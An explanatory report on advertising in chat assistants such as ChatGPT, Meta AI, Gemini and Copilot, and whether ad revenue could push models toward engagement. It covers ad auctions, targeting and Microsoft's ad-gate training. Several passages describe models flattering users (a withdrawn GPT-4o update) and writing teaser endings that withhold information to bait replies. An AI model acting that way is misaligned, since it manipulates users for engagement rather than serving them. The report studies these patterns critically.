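# Advertising in chat assistants and the engagement incentives it could give their models

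## What would it mean for ad revenue to give a chat assistant a hidden incentive?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI use a large language model to reply in ordinary language to whatever a user types. These models are expensive to run and many people use them without paying, so some companies now look to advertising for revenue. ChatGPT carries ads, and Meta uses conversations with its assistant to target ads.

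Advertisers might buy influence over a chat assistant's answers, but ad income could also shape the answers even if no advertiser has any say in them. A company that sells ads earns more when people chat more. If it also trains or chooses its models partly on how people respond, that process may favour replies that increase use or ad income, even though that is not a stated objective. This report calls this pressure a hidden engagement incentive. No public evidence found so far shows that ad revenue has entered the training of a deployed assistant.

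### How an assistant gets its habits

When a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool rug, an assistant might explain, then offer to cover old, dried stains as well. This small habit of ending with an offer can develop at any of several stages without anyone programming it.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. *How does reinforcement learning affect models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a collection written by three people: rude Larry, careful Bob and helpful Alice. The model becomes good at predicting each of them, and which one it imitates depends on the style of the prompt. At this stage, the model writes a closing offer only as a prediction of what someone, such as a polite shop assistant, might say.

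Developers then narrow the range of replies the model gives. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for ChatGPT. The company first trains the model on example replies written by humans or existing models. If many of those examples end with an offer, the model will learn to end its replies that way.

Next, in reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the training software adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Across the industry, much of the scoring is done by a reward model, a second model that developers train on judgments of replies so that it can rate far more of them than people could read. OpenAI combines and weights several reward signals, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules, and whether users like them.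 That list doesn't include closing offers, but if the people judging replies slightly prefer friendly endings, the reward model will score those endings slightly higher, and over many rounds of training the model can develop a fixed habit of writing them.

The company still has to decide which candidate to ship, a step known as release selection. OpenAI says it uses test sets, safety checks, hands-on trials by experts and finally a small A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get different versions and the company compares their thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns". It does not specify which patterns it compares or how much weight it gives them. The A/B test results can decide whether a model is released. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model because the users who tried it had responded well, even though some expert testers felt that its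 behaviour was slightly off. It began withdrawing the update within days because the model had started flattering users.

Finally, the company can change product settings, above all the system prompt, a set of standing instructions it places ahead of the conversation. This requires no retraining. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a system-prompt update in January 2026 that gave GPT-5.2 Instant a more conversational default personality. Adding one line about suggesting a next step could make the rug answer end with an offer, and the change could take effect overnight.

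### How the ads earn money

The ad system is the software that decides whether to show an ad and which one. It is separate from the answer model, the language model that writes the reply. Advertisers may pay for a display, for a click, or only when the user takes a further action, such as making a purchase. CPM ("cost per mille") is the price of a thousand displays, and CPC is the price of one click.

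Auctions usually set these prices. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays roughly what the runner-up offered, so an advertiser gains little by bidding less than the ad is worth to it. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) reports from OpenAI's documentation that ChatGPT sells ads by CPM and CPC through a second-price auction weighted by relevance. A carpet cleaner could therefore win the spot beside the rug answer over a car maker that bid more.

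The company that runs the assistant cares about a further figure, RPM: ad revenue per thousand units of use. Count use in turns, a turn being one user message and the reply to it, and

ad revenue = (number of turns ÷ 1,000) × RPM.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ads appear beside 100 of every 1,000 turns at a CPM of $30. Each ad brings in three cents, so RPM is $3. Now suppose the closing offer leads people to send 10% more messages. If the extra turns attract ads at the same rate and price, revenue also rises by 10%, without any change to the ad system. The extra turns use computing power, which costs money, so not all of the added revenue is profit.

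A flat subscription also gives the company an incentive to keep people coming back, since those people keep paying. This incentive is weaker than the one from ads because an extra message from a subscriber adds to the computing bill and brings in no revenue directly.

### What counts as engagement

Engagement means how much people use a product, and companies and researchers measure it in different ways. According to 9to5Mac, OpenAI says it measures success by return visits, not session length. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) studied 324,029 conversations from compar:IA, a site where visitors compare models. It measured whether the visitor asked a second question, which happened about 23% of the time, and whether the visitor came back on another day within a week. Slower first answers led to fewer second questions but made no clear difference to return visits. The choice of measure matters because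 the closing offer might likewise raise messages per conversation but leave return visits unchanged, or even reduce them if people find it tiresome.

Engagement partly measures usefulness, because people return to tools that work, but it is an unreliable measure. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chats of people, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots within months. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. This is a correlation, and a user's absorption in the chat might explain both the romance and the length. Still, a team that looked only at message counts would treat those conversations as successes.

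### An incentive without an intention

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) define a system as having an incentive for a behaviour to the extent that the behaviour would raise its measured performance. Unlike an intention, an incentive in this technical sense can exist without anyone wanting the outcome. It can also exist even if the system never learns the behaviour.

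The researchers tested this with a program that only predicted two numbers. The best prediction for each was zero, but a guess above 0.5 for one number made the other easier to predict in later rounds. Under ordinary training, the program didn't use this trick. The researchers then added an outer loop that ran several copies of the program side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. The measure of performance stayed the same, but the programs could now end up using the trick heavily. Each program was just a pair of adjustable numbers with no intentions, so this behavior came from the selection process.

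Release selection resembles that outer loop in comparing whole versions by what happened after people used them. An A/B test can measure whether the rug owner writes back, which a reward model that scores single replies cannot do. The experiment was a toy, and companies compare far fewer candidates than such a loop does, so the result shows only that selection can bring out a behaviour that training alone had not.

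An incentive can be hidden in three senses. The stated objective may leave it out, as when a company lists correctness and safety but its tests also favour longer chats. It may be hidden from users, who read the assistant's closing offer but can't see what caused it. The developer may also be unaware of it.

This last possibility is real. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, from April 2026, traces the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which the company had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors with creatures in them. According to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, OpenAI found the cause by comparing training replies that contained creature words with replies that did not. One reward signal had scored the replies with creature words higher than otherwise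 similar ones. The Nerdy setting accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, and the habit spread to other settings. OpenAI started training GPT-5.5 before it found the root cause. People noticed the goblins because they were odd, but a habit of ending replies with an offer of more help could arise by the same kind of accident and go unnoticed for much longer, because it looks like good manners.

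An engagement incentive is hidden if the stated objective leaves it out, whether or not the developer knows about it. Krueger and colleagues use the word in nearly the opposite way. They call an incentive hidden when the learning system behaves as if it were absent, and the trouble starts when a change in training reveals it.

### A paid answer is something else

In a paid answer, an advertiser buys words. The maker of a stain remover pays, and the rug answer recommends its product. Qiu and Mei extend the idea beyond product mentions to framing (a supplement industry pays for answers about fatigue to dwell on vitamin deficiency), to steering the user's next step, and to shaping preferences over many conversations. They measure the influence as a difference between two probabilities:

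P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c).

Here x is a product, u is the user's preferences, c is the situation, π is the commercial intervention, and ∅ means no intervention. The result is how much the intervention increases the probability that the assistant recommends the product or that the user chooses it.

An engagement incentive favors replies that create more opportunities to show ads, even if no advertiser influences what the replies say. In the rug example, the difference above could be zero for every stain remover on the market, and the company would still earn more because the conversation continued and left room for another ad. Labelling ads and separating them from the text addresses the paid answer but doesn't reduce this incentive.

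*Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic's February 2026 post promising to keep its assistant free of ads, makes the same distinction. It argues that even ads kept separate from the replies create a reason to optimize for how long people stay and how often they return, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts, so it has an interest in this argument, and the post offers no evidence that any competitor has trained a model for engagement. The forum post *Ads, Incentives, and Destiny* also distinguishes the temptation to blur ads into answers from the simpler fact that people who spend more time in the product see more ads.

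Perplexity, an AI search company, once let advertisers pay for the suggested next step through "Sponsored Follow-Up Questions", which it has reportedly phased out. If a chat assistant ends an answer about rugs with an offer of more help, that offer might be a paid placement, the product of an engagement incentive, or ordinary helpfulness. Readers often can't tell which from the wording alone.

### When the closing offer serves the user

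One way to check for a hidden incentive is to compare the assistant's first answer with the one it would have given if nobody were counting messages. If an assistant fully explains how to get wine out of a rug and then offers to cover dried stains, the offer helps some users who would not have thought to ask, and the rest can stop reading. But if it ends by saying that one common mistake makes wine stains permanent and asks whether the user would like to know what it is, it has withheld a warning that belonged in the first answer. This doesn't help the user, but a reply adds one message to the usage figure, just as a reply to the useful offer would, so the figure can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

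Examples of both kinds circulated in March 2026. TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions* describes ChatGPT fully explaining heart valve surgery, then offering to cover risks, survival rates and famous patients. The writer called this clickbait, though someone facing the operation might well want the survival rates. MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* reproduces a worse case, in which an answer about a haircut ended by hinting at "one very specific mistake" stylists make without naming it.

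*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in assistants, counts endings like the one in the haircut example as engagement hooks. Its grading instructions cover withheld information that the assistant could have given at once and loose ends that give the user a reason to return, but they exempt cases where the user asked for a chatty companion. Plain offers of more help are harder to classify. In *Feedback on Forced Follow-Up Prompts in ChatGPT*, a daily user acknowledges that closing questions may help people who do not know how to continue, but finds them artificial.

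On 16 March 2026 OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing". The source of the teasers is less clear. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a personal post by a researcher about to join the safety organisation Apollo Research, reports tests of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic without any system prompt. The models' 864 replies to assorted questions contained no teasers, though plain offers of further help appeared in 6% to 71% of replies, depending on the model. The researcher also saw the teasers disappear from several ChatGPT models at about the same time, and attributes this to a change in the system prompt.

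That is a reasonable guess, and the post presents its timeline as speculative. The post also includes the possibility that reinforcement learning left a tendency that the prompt then triggered. OpenAI did not give a cause in its note. ChatGPT had started showing ads the month before, but no public evidence connects the two.

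## Which companies earn advertising money from chats, and what do they use from them?

A company can earn advertising money from chats by selling ad space beside the assistant's replies, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT, or by using what people tell the assistant to choose the ads they see elsewhere, as Meta does on Facebook and Instagram. Google sells ad space in its search engine's AI answers and, as of December 2026, appears to be preparing to do the same in its Gemini assistant. The two methods create different incentives because a longer chat gives OpenAI more ad space to sell, while Meta gains only what it learns about the user.

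### ChatGPT, from a US test to 89 countries

By September 2025, OpenAI was recruiting engineers to build an advertising system. According to the trade site PPC Land, its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in December and postponed the ads so the company could concentrate on the chatbot itself, because Google's Gemini was gaining ground. OpenAI announced a test in January 2026 and began showing ads to some users in the United States on 9 February.

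OpenAI's *Δοκιμές διαφημίσεων στο ChatGPT* (2026), a notice the company has since updated, describes the terms of the test. Logged-in adults on the free tier and on Go, a low-cost subscription, saw ads. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans did not, nor did business and education customers. OpenAI's sample image shows a labelled ad for an enchilada kit below ChatGPT's advice on planning the dishes for a shared meal.

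In late March OpenAI called the early results encouraging, saying that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed them. It gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how small a change those measures could detect. It then took the ads to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in May it announced pilots in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. By then advertisers in the United States could also reach people who used ChatGPT without logging in, according to Digiday's *'Expand thoughtfully'*.

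OpenAI first sold ads to a small group of advertisers and then added large agencies. In May it also let businesses sign up through a self-service site called Ads Manager, where they could set a budget and upload their own ads, as described in OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). They could pay per click as well as per display, and could install tracking software to see whether a click led to a purchase. The pilot had a little over 600 advertisers in its first two months, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *OpenAI ad pilot surpasses $100M run rate within weeks of launch*. On 21 October, OpenAI said more than 100,000 advertisers had run a campaign. The Standard's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*, citing Reuters, reports that the expansion that day brought the total to 89 countries.

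Ads in ChatGPT first appeared below replies, and in autumn 2026 OpenAI began placing them beside generated images too. In September it started testing "business-sponsored agents" with selected US advertisers. In its October announcement, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026), OpenAI also wrote of finding "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers in ChatGPT. A native ad takes the form of the material around it. OpenAI has not described what it has in mind, but native formats would make it harder for the company to keep its promise to separate ads visibly from answers.

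### What the ads bring in

OpenAI reports its ad income as an annualized run rate, which is what it would earn in a full year at the pace of a recent short period. The figure passed $100 million in March 2026. By the end of August it had reached $1 billion, less than 200 days after launch, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Daily Upside points out that a business will not necessarily earn its run rate over a year. A pace of $1 billion a year is about $83 million a month.

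This is a lot of money for a new product, but it is little per user. OpenAI counted more than a billion weekly users in August, so the ads were bringing in less than a dollar a year per user, although that count includes subscribers who see no ads. OpenAI advises advertisers who pay by the click to start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. If all the income came from clicks at $4 each, the August pace would require 250 million clicks a year, or one for every four weekly users. The real number will differ because some advertisers pay for displays instead of clicks, and those who pay by the click may pay less than their maximum bid.

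The tenfold rise in income between March and August is weak evidence of whether people were chatting more. In those months OpenAI entered dozens of countries and went from hundreds of advertisers to tens of thousands, and either change would raise income even if every conversation stayed the same length. OpenAI publishes neither the number of turns nor the income per thousand turns (RPM), so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to the rise.

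AdClarity, a firm that tracks advertising, estimated that advertisers spent an average of about $109 million a month on ChatGPT ads between the February launch and early May, Digiday reported. That is thirteen times the monthly income implied by OpenAI's March figure, and higher than even the August pace, so the estimate and OpenAI's figures can't both be accurate measures of the same revenue. OpenAI's figure is the better guide because the company knows its own receipts, though it is also considering a stock market listing, which gives it a strong reason to announce growth.

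In April, OpenAI said it expected $2.5 billion from ads in 2026. EMARKETER's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate puts its 2026 target within closer reach* treats the $1 billion annual run rate reached in August as progress towards that target. It was progress, but most of the target remained. Even if the ads had earned at the August rate since launch, they would have brought in less than $0.6 billion by the end of that month, and would then have had to earn at nearly six times that rate for the rest of the year to reach $2.5 billion. PYMNTS, citing Fortune, nevertheless describes OpenAI as on its way to $2.5 billion in "booked" ad revenue. Booked revenue may include orders that advertisers have placed but not yet used, which could explain part of the gap.

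OpenAI has also had more ad space than it could sell. It signed deals with Magnite and PubMatic to fill unused space in ChatGPT, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*, which cites three people familiar with the deals. Advertisers use these companies' software to set budgets, upload ads and bid for space on many websites at once. OpenAI had already said in May, of its other technology partners, that its own ad system makes all decisions about which ads to deliver.

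If a company can't fill the ad space it already has, an extra message from a user mostly adds more unsold space and computing costs. Once there are enough advertisers to fill every suitable space, an extra message brings in money. The incentive to lengthen conversations should therefore grow as deals like these succeed, even if OpenAI changes nothing about how it builds its models. This is an inference from how the business works, and no one has published figures that would test it.

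### What selects a ChatGPT ad, and what a user can turn off

At the start of the test, OpenAI matched ads to the topic of the current conversation and the user's past chats and interactions with ads. Someone researching recipes might see an ad for meal kits. By August, the company described its use of past chats more loosely, as context from the user's "broader ChatGPT experience", which it may use depending on the user's country and settings.

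Advertisers do not see the conversations. OpenAI says they receive only totals, such as the number of displays and clicks. Advertisers can also upload lists of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers, which OpenAI matches to ChatGPT accounts so that the ads reach those people. The news site 404 Media tested this in autumn 2026 by placing two ads telling users that OpenAI was hiring people to read chats. The Insider, a Russian-language outlet, relays its findings. Advertisers can aim ads at a list only if it has more than 25,000 matches, and they can use lists with fewer matches only to exclude people. OpenAI told 404 Media that it usually deletes the files within a day and that advertisers never learn which users matched.

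The minimum list size is consistent with OpenAI's February promise of guardrails against narrow targeting, since it prevents advertisers from using a list to reach one person or a small office. But a shop with many customers can now reach them in ChatGPT while they are discussing what to buy.

OpenAI does not show ads to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18. It also does not place ads near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics. The topic restriction applies to where an ad appears, which leaves open whether a past conversation about an illness could influence an ad shown later beside a recipe.

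Users can dismiss an ad, ask why they are seeing it, and delete the data OpenAI holds about their ads. They can also turn off personalization, and a separate switch controls the use of past chats and memory (the information ChatGPT keeps about a user between conversations). Neither switch removes the ads. 404 Media confirmed that with personalization off, the system still chooses ads based on the current conversation. For example, a user who asks about stained rugs will still see ads for carpet cleaners.

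Users can remove ads altogether by paying for Plus or Pro. At launch, OpenAI also let free users turn off ads in exchange for fewer free messages a day. This makes sense for the company, because computing costs money and a free user without ads brings in none. But it also explicitly links use to ad income in the product's design, since free users who see ads are allowed more messages than those who refuse them. Anyone who later compares the two groups to find out how ads affect behaviour will have to account for the message limit and for the fact that users in the ad-free group chose to join it.

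### Meta uses the chat to choose ads in the feed

Meta earns its money from advertising in the feeds of Facebook and Instagram, and since 16 December 2025 it has used typed and spoken conversations with its AI features to choose what appears there. Meta (2025) announced the change in early October, when it said that more than a billion people used its assistant every month. In its example, someone who talks to Meta AI about hiking might later see friends' posts about trails, suggested hiking groups and ads for boots.

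Under its revised privacy policy, Facebook collects replies, requested actions and feedback as well as users' prompts, according to Open Terms Archive's comparison of the terms, *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*. Facebook also records what other people tell the assistant about a user. It may use these interactions to personalize and improve its products. Improving them could include training models, so the same conversation may be used for both personalization and training. However, the policy change is not evidence that Facebook uses ad income or ad clicks in training.

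Meta says it excludes conversations about religious views, sexual orientation, political views, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs and trade union membership when it chooses which ads to show people. Meta did not extend this promise in its announcement to the posts and videos it recommends. Conversations with Meta AI on WhatsApp do not affect what a person sees on Instagram unless they have added WhatsApp to Accounts Center, the feature that links someone's Meta accounts.

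Meta offers no general opt-out from the use of chats for advertising. Its privacy policy manager, Christy Harris, said so before the change took effect, according to Reporter.gr's *Η Meta θα χρησιμοποιεί τις συνομιλίες των χρηστών με το chatbot της*, which draws on Bloomberg. Meta points users to Ads Preferences, where they can adjust the ads they see, but this does not stop the company from using their chats. Meta introduced the change in "most regions" and said it hoped to reach the rest soon, without naming the places it had left out.

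It is hard to say how far this arrangement rewards longer chats. Meta earns the money when somebody scrolls past an ad on Instagram, and a conversation helps it choose a better ad to show. In the formula, this raises the feed's RPM. If a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool rug, Meta already learns from the first message most of what a carpet cleaner would pay for. It would learn much more from a later mention of a new puppy than from a second message about the rug. Meta therefore has an incentive to get people to reveal things about themselves, and longer chats help only to the extent that people reveal more in them. Time spent with the assistant may also be time away from the feed, where the ads are. Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune that one expert expected Meta would next design bots that keep people talking. That could happen, but targeting alone gives Meta less reason to do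 it than ads inside the chat would.

Meta has also been considering ads in its assistant. On an earnings call in spring 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he saw "a large opportunity" in showing ads or product recommendations there. Engadget's *Meta is a mulling ads and a 'premium' version* quotes him as saying that Meta would first be "largely focused on scaling and deepening engagement for at least the next year". His remarks show that he planned to increase engagement before earning income from the assistant, but they describe a business plan and do not show how Meta trains its models.

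Meta has since taken some steps towards selling things in the chat. Social Media Today's *Meta tests shopping AI chatbot in US* describes a test in the United States of a shopping feature that answers requests for product suggestions with a row of pictures, prices and brand names. The article calls these recommendations and does not suggest that brands pay to appear. Meta has also added subscriptions, according to Hutchinson's August report, *Meta adds new AI subscription packages* (2026). Facebook's revised policy already allows the company to personalize ads within its AI features, but no public report found so far shows that Meta has begun to sell ads in chats.

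### Google has ads in AI search and none yet in Gemini

Google started showing ads in AI answers before OpenAI did. In October 2024, it began putting them into AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results, for mobile users in the United States. The ads were still rare more than a year later, when a tracking firm checked 25,000 results pages and found them on 13, or about one page in 1,900, PPC Land reported.

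Google's AI Mode, a version of its search in which people converse with the search engine, more closely resembles ChatGPT. It had more than a billion monthly users by May 2026. A paid listing can appear in the middle of the generated answer, among the unpaid recommendations, with a "Sponsored" tag, according to MediaPost's *Google 'Sponsored' Ads Emerge In AI Mode* (2026). In ordinary search, people also recognize ads by their position at the top of the page, but PPC Land notes that this clue disappears inside a conversational answer. OpenAI instead places its ads outside the reply.

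In late October Google extended AI Mode ads from the United States to ten more countries, including India, Australia, Canada and Nigeria, and introduced ads on follow-up questions for US users (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). Google can now earn money directly from follow-up questions in AI Mode, which gives it a financial interest in ending answers with offers that invite them. Nobody has shown that this interest has affected how its models write.

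Google also has a reason to seek more ad revenue from each conversation. On 28 October its chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, acknowledged that searches in AI Mode still earn less than traditional ones, according to TecnoAndroid's *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*. Google therefore loses some income on every search that moves to AI Mode until the ads there catch up. Its search advertising brought in about €55 billion in the third quarter of 2026, roughly half of the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet. ChatGPT's August pace comes to about $0.25 billion a quarter, less than a two-hundredth of that. Two weeks after Schindler's remark, Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows*, described an AI Mode answer with four sponsored placements, though a single example can't show how common this is.

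The Gemini app, Google's stand-alone assistant, still has no ads, but the company has become more open to them. In January 2026, Google's head of global ads said there were "no plans" for ads in the app. By the end of April, Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, was open to the idea and suggested that formats that worked in AI Mode could move to Gemini, according to Android Authority's *Gemini’s clean chat interface may not stay ad-free for long* (2026).

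In December the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, found a job listing from Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, for a manager to design the app's advertising systems. The work included software to recognize over several turns of a chat that a person is interested in a product, and then find suitable offers from advertisers. When the Bureau contacted Google, the company changed the job title to refer to monetization instead of ads but left the duties unchanged. *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats* (Dergarabedian, 2026) also reports this change. The listing doesn't prove that Gemini will carry ads, though Dergarabedian treats their arrival as decided. TecnoAndroid notes that Google hasn't given a launch date, listed any countries or said whether subscribers would see ads.

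The job's placement in DeepMind may be more telling, because DeepMind also trains the answer model. Designing an ad system there would put both kinds of work under one management. Ad data would not necessarily reach the training process, but keeping the two separate would depend on DeepMind's internal rules, without a boundary between divisions.

By default, Google does not use Gemini chats to select ads. It plans to let people connect their chats to its AI search, and if they do, the chats could influence the ads they see in search. In October Google updated its privacy policy to clarify that it could personalize ads with information shared through Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets its AI draw on a user's own data. Google does not use the contents of Gmail, Drive and Photos to target ads unless the user connects them, according to Slashdot's *Google Says Gmail and Photos Data Shared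 with AI Search* (2026). Meta AI's users, by contrast, have no way to stop their private material from affecting ads.

### The arrangements side by side

Anthropic runs no ads in Claude. It promoted this in Super Bowl commercials in February 2026, in which an AI assistant interrupted useful advice to advertise fictional products. Perplexity has reportedly dropped its sponsored follow-up questions. The comparison below is current as of December 2026 and does not cover Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, which also have both assistants and advertising businesses.

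| Service | Where the ads appear | What from the chats selects them | Who is exempt | What users can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Below replies and beside generated images, in 89 countries | The current conversation; with personalization on, also signals from wider use, such as past chats | Plus, Pro, business and education plans; accounts of known or predicted under-18s; at launch, free users who accepted fewer messages | Personalization and the use of past chats, but not ads matched to the current chat |
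| Meta AI | In the feeds of Meta's other products; no paid ads reported in the chat | Typed and spoken conversations, except on seven sensitive topics | People in regions that Meta has not named | No opt-out; users can adjust Ads Preferences or keep WhatsApp out of Accounts Center |
| Google AI Overviews and AI Mode | Within or alongside the generated answer | The question and, in the US, follow-up questions; connected personal data | For AI Mode, people in countries where Google has not yet introduced the ads | The connection to personal data, which is off by default |
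| Gemini app | No ads so far | Nothing by default; a planned link would let chats influence ads in search | Everyone, so far | The planned link will be optional |
| Claude | No ads | Nothing | Everyone | Not applicable |

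## How does an ad system choose an ad in a conversation, and what makes it earn more?

A search engine can match an ad to the few words someone types, but an ad system in a chat needs the earlier conversation to interpret a message such as "cheaper ones". OpenAI and Microsoft have each described using a second language model, separate from the one that answers the user, to infer what the user might want to buy and to search for ads.

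### From conversation to auction in ChatGPT

OpenAI calls this second model the orchestrator. It is a custom model that interprets what a user wants across several messages (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). Two OpenAI engineering leads, Ritendra Datta and Karthik Gopalratnam, described it in a post on 21 October 2026.

The orchestrator first looks for buying intent and writes one or more search queries, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about a two-day trip to Yosemite and then about a shoe brand's new products. The user hasn't connected the two questions, but the orchestrator may combine them into the query "shoes appropriate for hiking trip".

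Next, the system searches its stock of ads. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), it uses both the queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. An ad for a wool-safe stain remover could therefore match a question about wine on a rug even if the two share no words.

The system then filters and scores the ads it has found. ChatGPT gets too many requests for people to enforce the written ad policies, so OpenAI turns them into machine learning models, Datta told AdExchanger. Under OpenAI's rule against ads near mental health topics, these models are meant to block ads when people discuss their own mental health, but may allow them when someone is learning about mental illness in general.

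OpenAI says the orchestrator considers an ad's value to the user before its value to the advertiser. For example, Asad Awan, who leads product and engineering for OpenAI's ads, told AdExchanger that a traveller who plans to drive their own car should not see an ad for car rental. The system also uses predictions of clicks and purchases. If no ad passes, it shows none, which OpenAI's post calls "an ordinary, successful outcome".

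The remaining candidates enter the second-price auction. *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's guide for advertisers, describes it as "relevance-weighted". Such auctions commonly multiply each bid by a relevance score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a carpet cleaner bids $3 a click for the spot beside the rug answer and has a relevance of 0.9, while a car maker bids $5 and has a relevance of 0.3. The scores are 2.7 and 1.5, so the carpet cleaner wins. It pays just enough to match the car maker's score, which is 1.5 ÷ 0.9, or $1.67 a click. If a second carpet cleaner with the same relevance bids $2.50, the winner's price rises to $2.50. So a conversation earns more when several companies sell what the user needs. OpenAI's scoring is more complicated, and Awan said that a brand's popularity and the quality of its web page can also affect the result.

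The ad system runs separately from the answer model, so a delay in choosing an ad doesn't hold up the reply. Network traffic captured for Buchodi's *How ChatGPT serves ads. Here's the full attribution loop* is consistent with this design. ChatGPT's servers sent each ad as a separate item in the same stream as the reply, while the answer model was still responding. One account received six different ads in six conversations, each loosely related to the conversation's topic. The match could be crude, as when planning a trip to Beijing brought up an ad for Chinese food delivery.

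For users who allow personalization, the ad doesn't have to match the current topic. Awan described a user who talks about hiking in Yosemite and days later, while asking for help with a work email, sees an ad for discounted hiking shoes. What people reveal in one conversation can make later ones more valuable. This gives OpenAI some of the same interest in personal details that Meta has.

Awan also told AdExchanger that OpenAI doesn't use ads to keep people on the platform longer. That may well be true, but longer conversations could still earn OpenAI more money.

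### Microsoft's gate and the price of a wrong ad

Microsoft has published more about how it trains such a system. *AdsWorldEngine* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one deployed in Copilot, the company's chat assistant. A gate checks each turn before the system searches for ads. Fixed rules block some turns for policy or privacy reasons. For the rest, a trained model assesses whether an ad would help the user with their current task.

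To train this model, the researchers collected 30,000 conversations that human annotators had labeled as suitable or unsuitable for an ad. In one, a user asks which shade of concealer fits them. The annotators labeled it unsuitable because the user wanted advice that the assistant could give, and an ad would only distract. GPT-5, given only written instructions, labeled it suitable because the user would probably need to buy concealer.

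The researchers had GPT-5 write an explanation for each human label, and discarded the explanations that contradicted the label or the guidelines. They trained the gate to imitate 24,000 of the remaining examples, then used another 3,000 for reinforcement learning with these rewards:

| Annotators' judgment | Gate allows ads | Gate blocks ads |
|---|---|---|
| An ad is suitable | +1 | −1 |
| An ad is unsuitable | −2 | +1 |

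The researchers penalize the gate twice as much for wrongly showing an ad as for missing an opportunity, because they expect a wrongly shown ad to do more damage to users' trust. If p is the probability that the annotators would approve an ad, allowing it gives an average score of p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2, and blocking it gives (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. Allowing is better when p exceeds 0.6. With equal penalties the threshold would be 0.5, so the heavier penalty makes the gate only modestly more cautious.

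Even this modest caution could disappear in training. Zuo and colleagues used GRPO, a method in which the model answers the same question several times and the software compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If half the answers are right, the rewards on an unsuitable turn are 1 and −2, each 1.5 from the average. On a suitable turn they are 1 and −1, each 1 from the average. Standard GRPO divides these differences by the spread of the rewards, which turns both into 1 and erases the extra penalty. The researchers left out this division.

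The researchers report the gate's accuracy only relative to GPT-5 with written instructions. After imitation training alone, the gate allowed unsuitable ads 75% less often than GPT-5 but identified 17% fewer of the suitable turns, which the researchers considered too conservative. After reinforcement learning, it identified as many suitable turns as GPT-5 and allowed unsuitable ads 39% less often. That is still about two and a half times the rate after imitation training alone.

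These changes and the reported changes in balanced accuracy imply that the final gate allowed ads on about 95% of suitable turns and 7% of unsuitable ones. This assumes that balanced accuracy has its usual meaning, the average of the accuracy on suitable turns and the accuracy on unsuitable ones. Most conversations probably aren't suitable for ads. If only a fifth of turns were suitable and the error rates stayed the same, the annotators would have blocked nearly a quarter of the turns that passed this model. The fixed rules may catch some of those.

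### Choosing three ads, and testing the result on revenue

Once a turn passes the gate, Microsoft's orchestrator chooses the ads. In one example, a user asks for beach holidays at Christmas with temperatures above 28°C and a direct flight from Heathrow of no more than 12 hours. After seeing some options, the user writes "Anything not in the Caribbean." The orchestrator keeps the earlier conditions and writes three queries, for the Indian Ocean, the Middle East and Africa. The search returns several near-duplicates and a property in inland Britain. The orchestrator removes these and selects three ads.

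It also learns not to treat the assistant's suggestions as the user's wishes. Copilot had mentioned luxury and family resorts, but the user hadn't asked for either, so the queries included neither. This limits how much the answer model's wording can affect the choice of ad.

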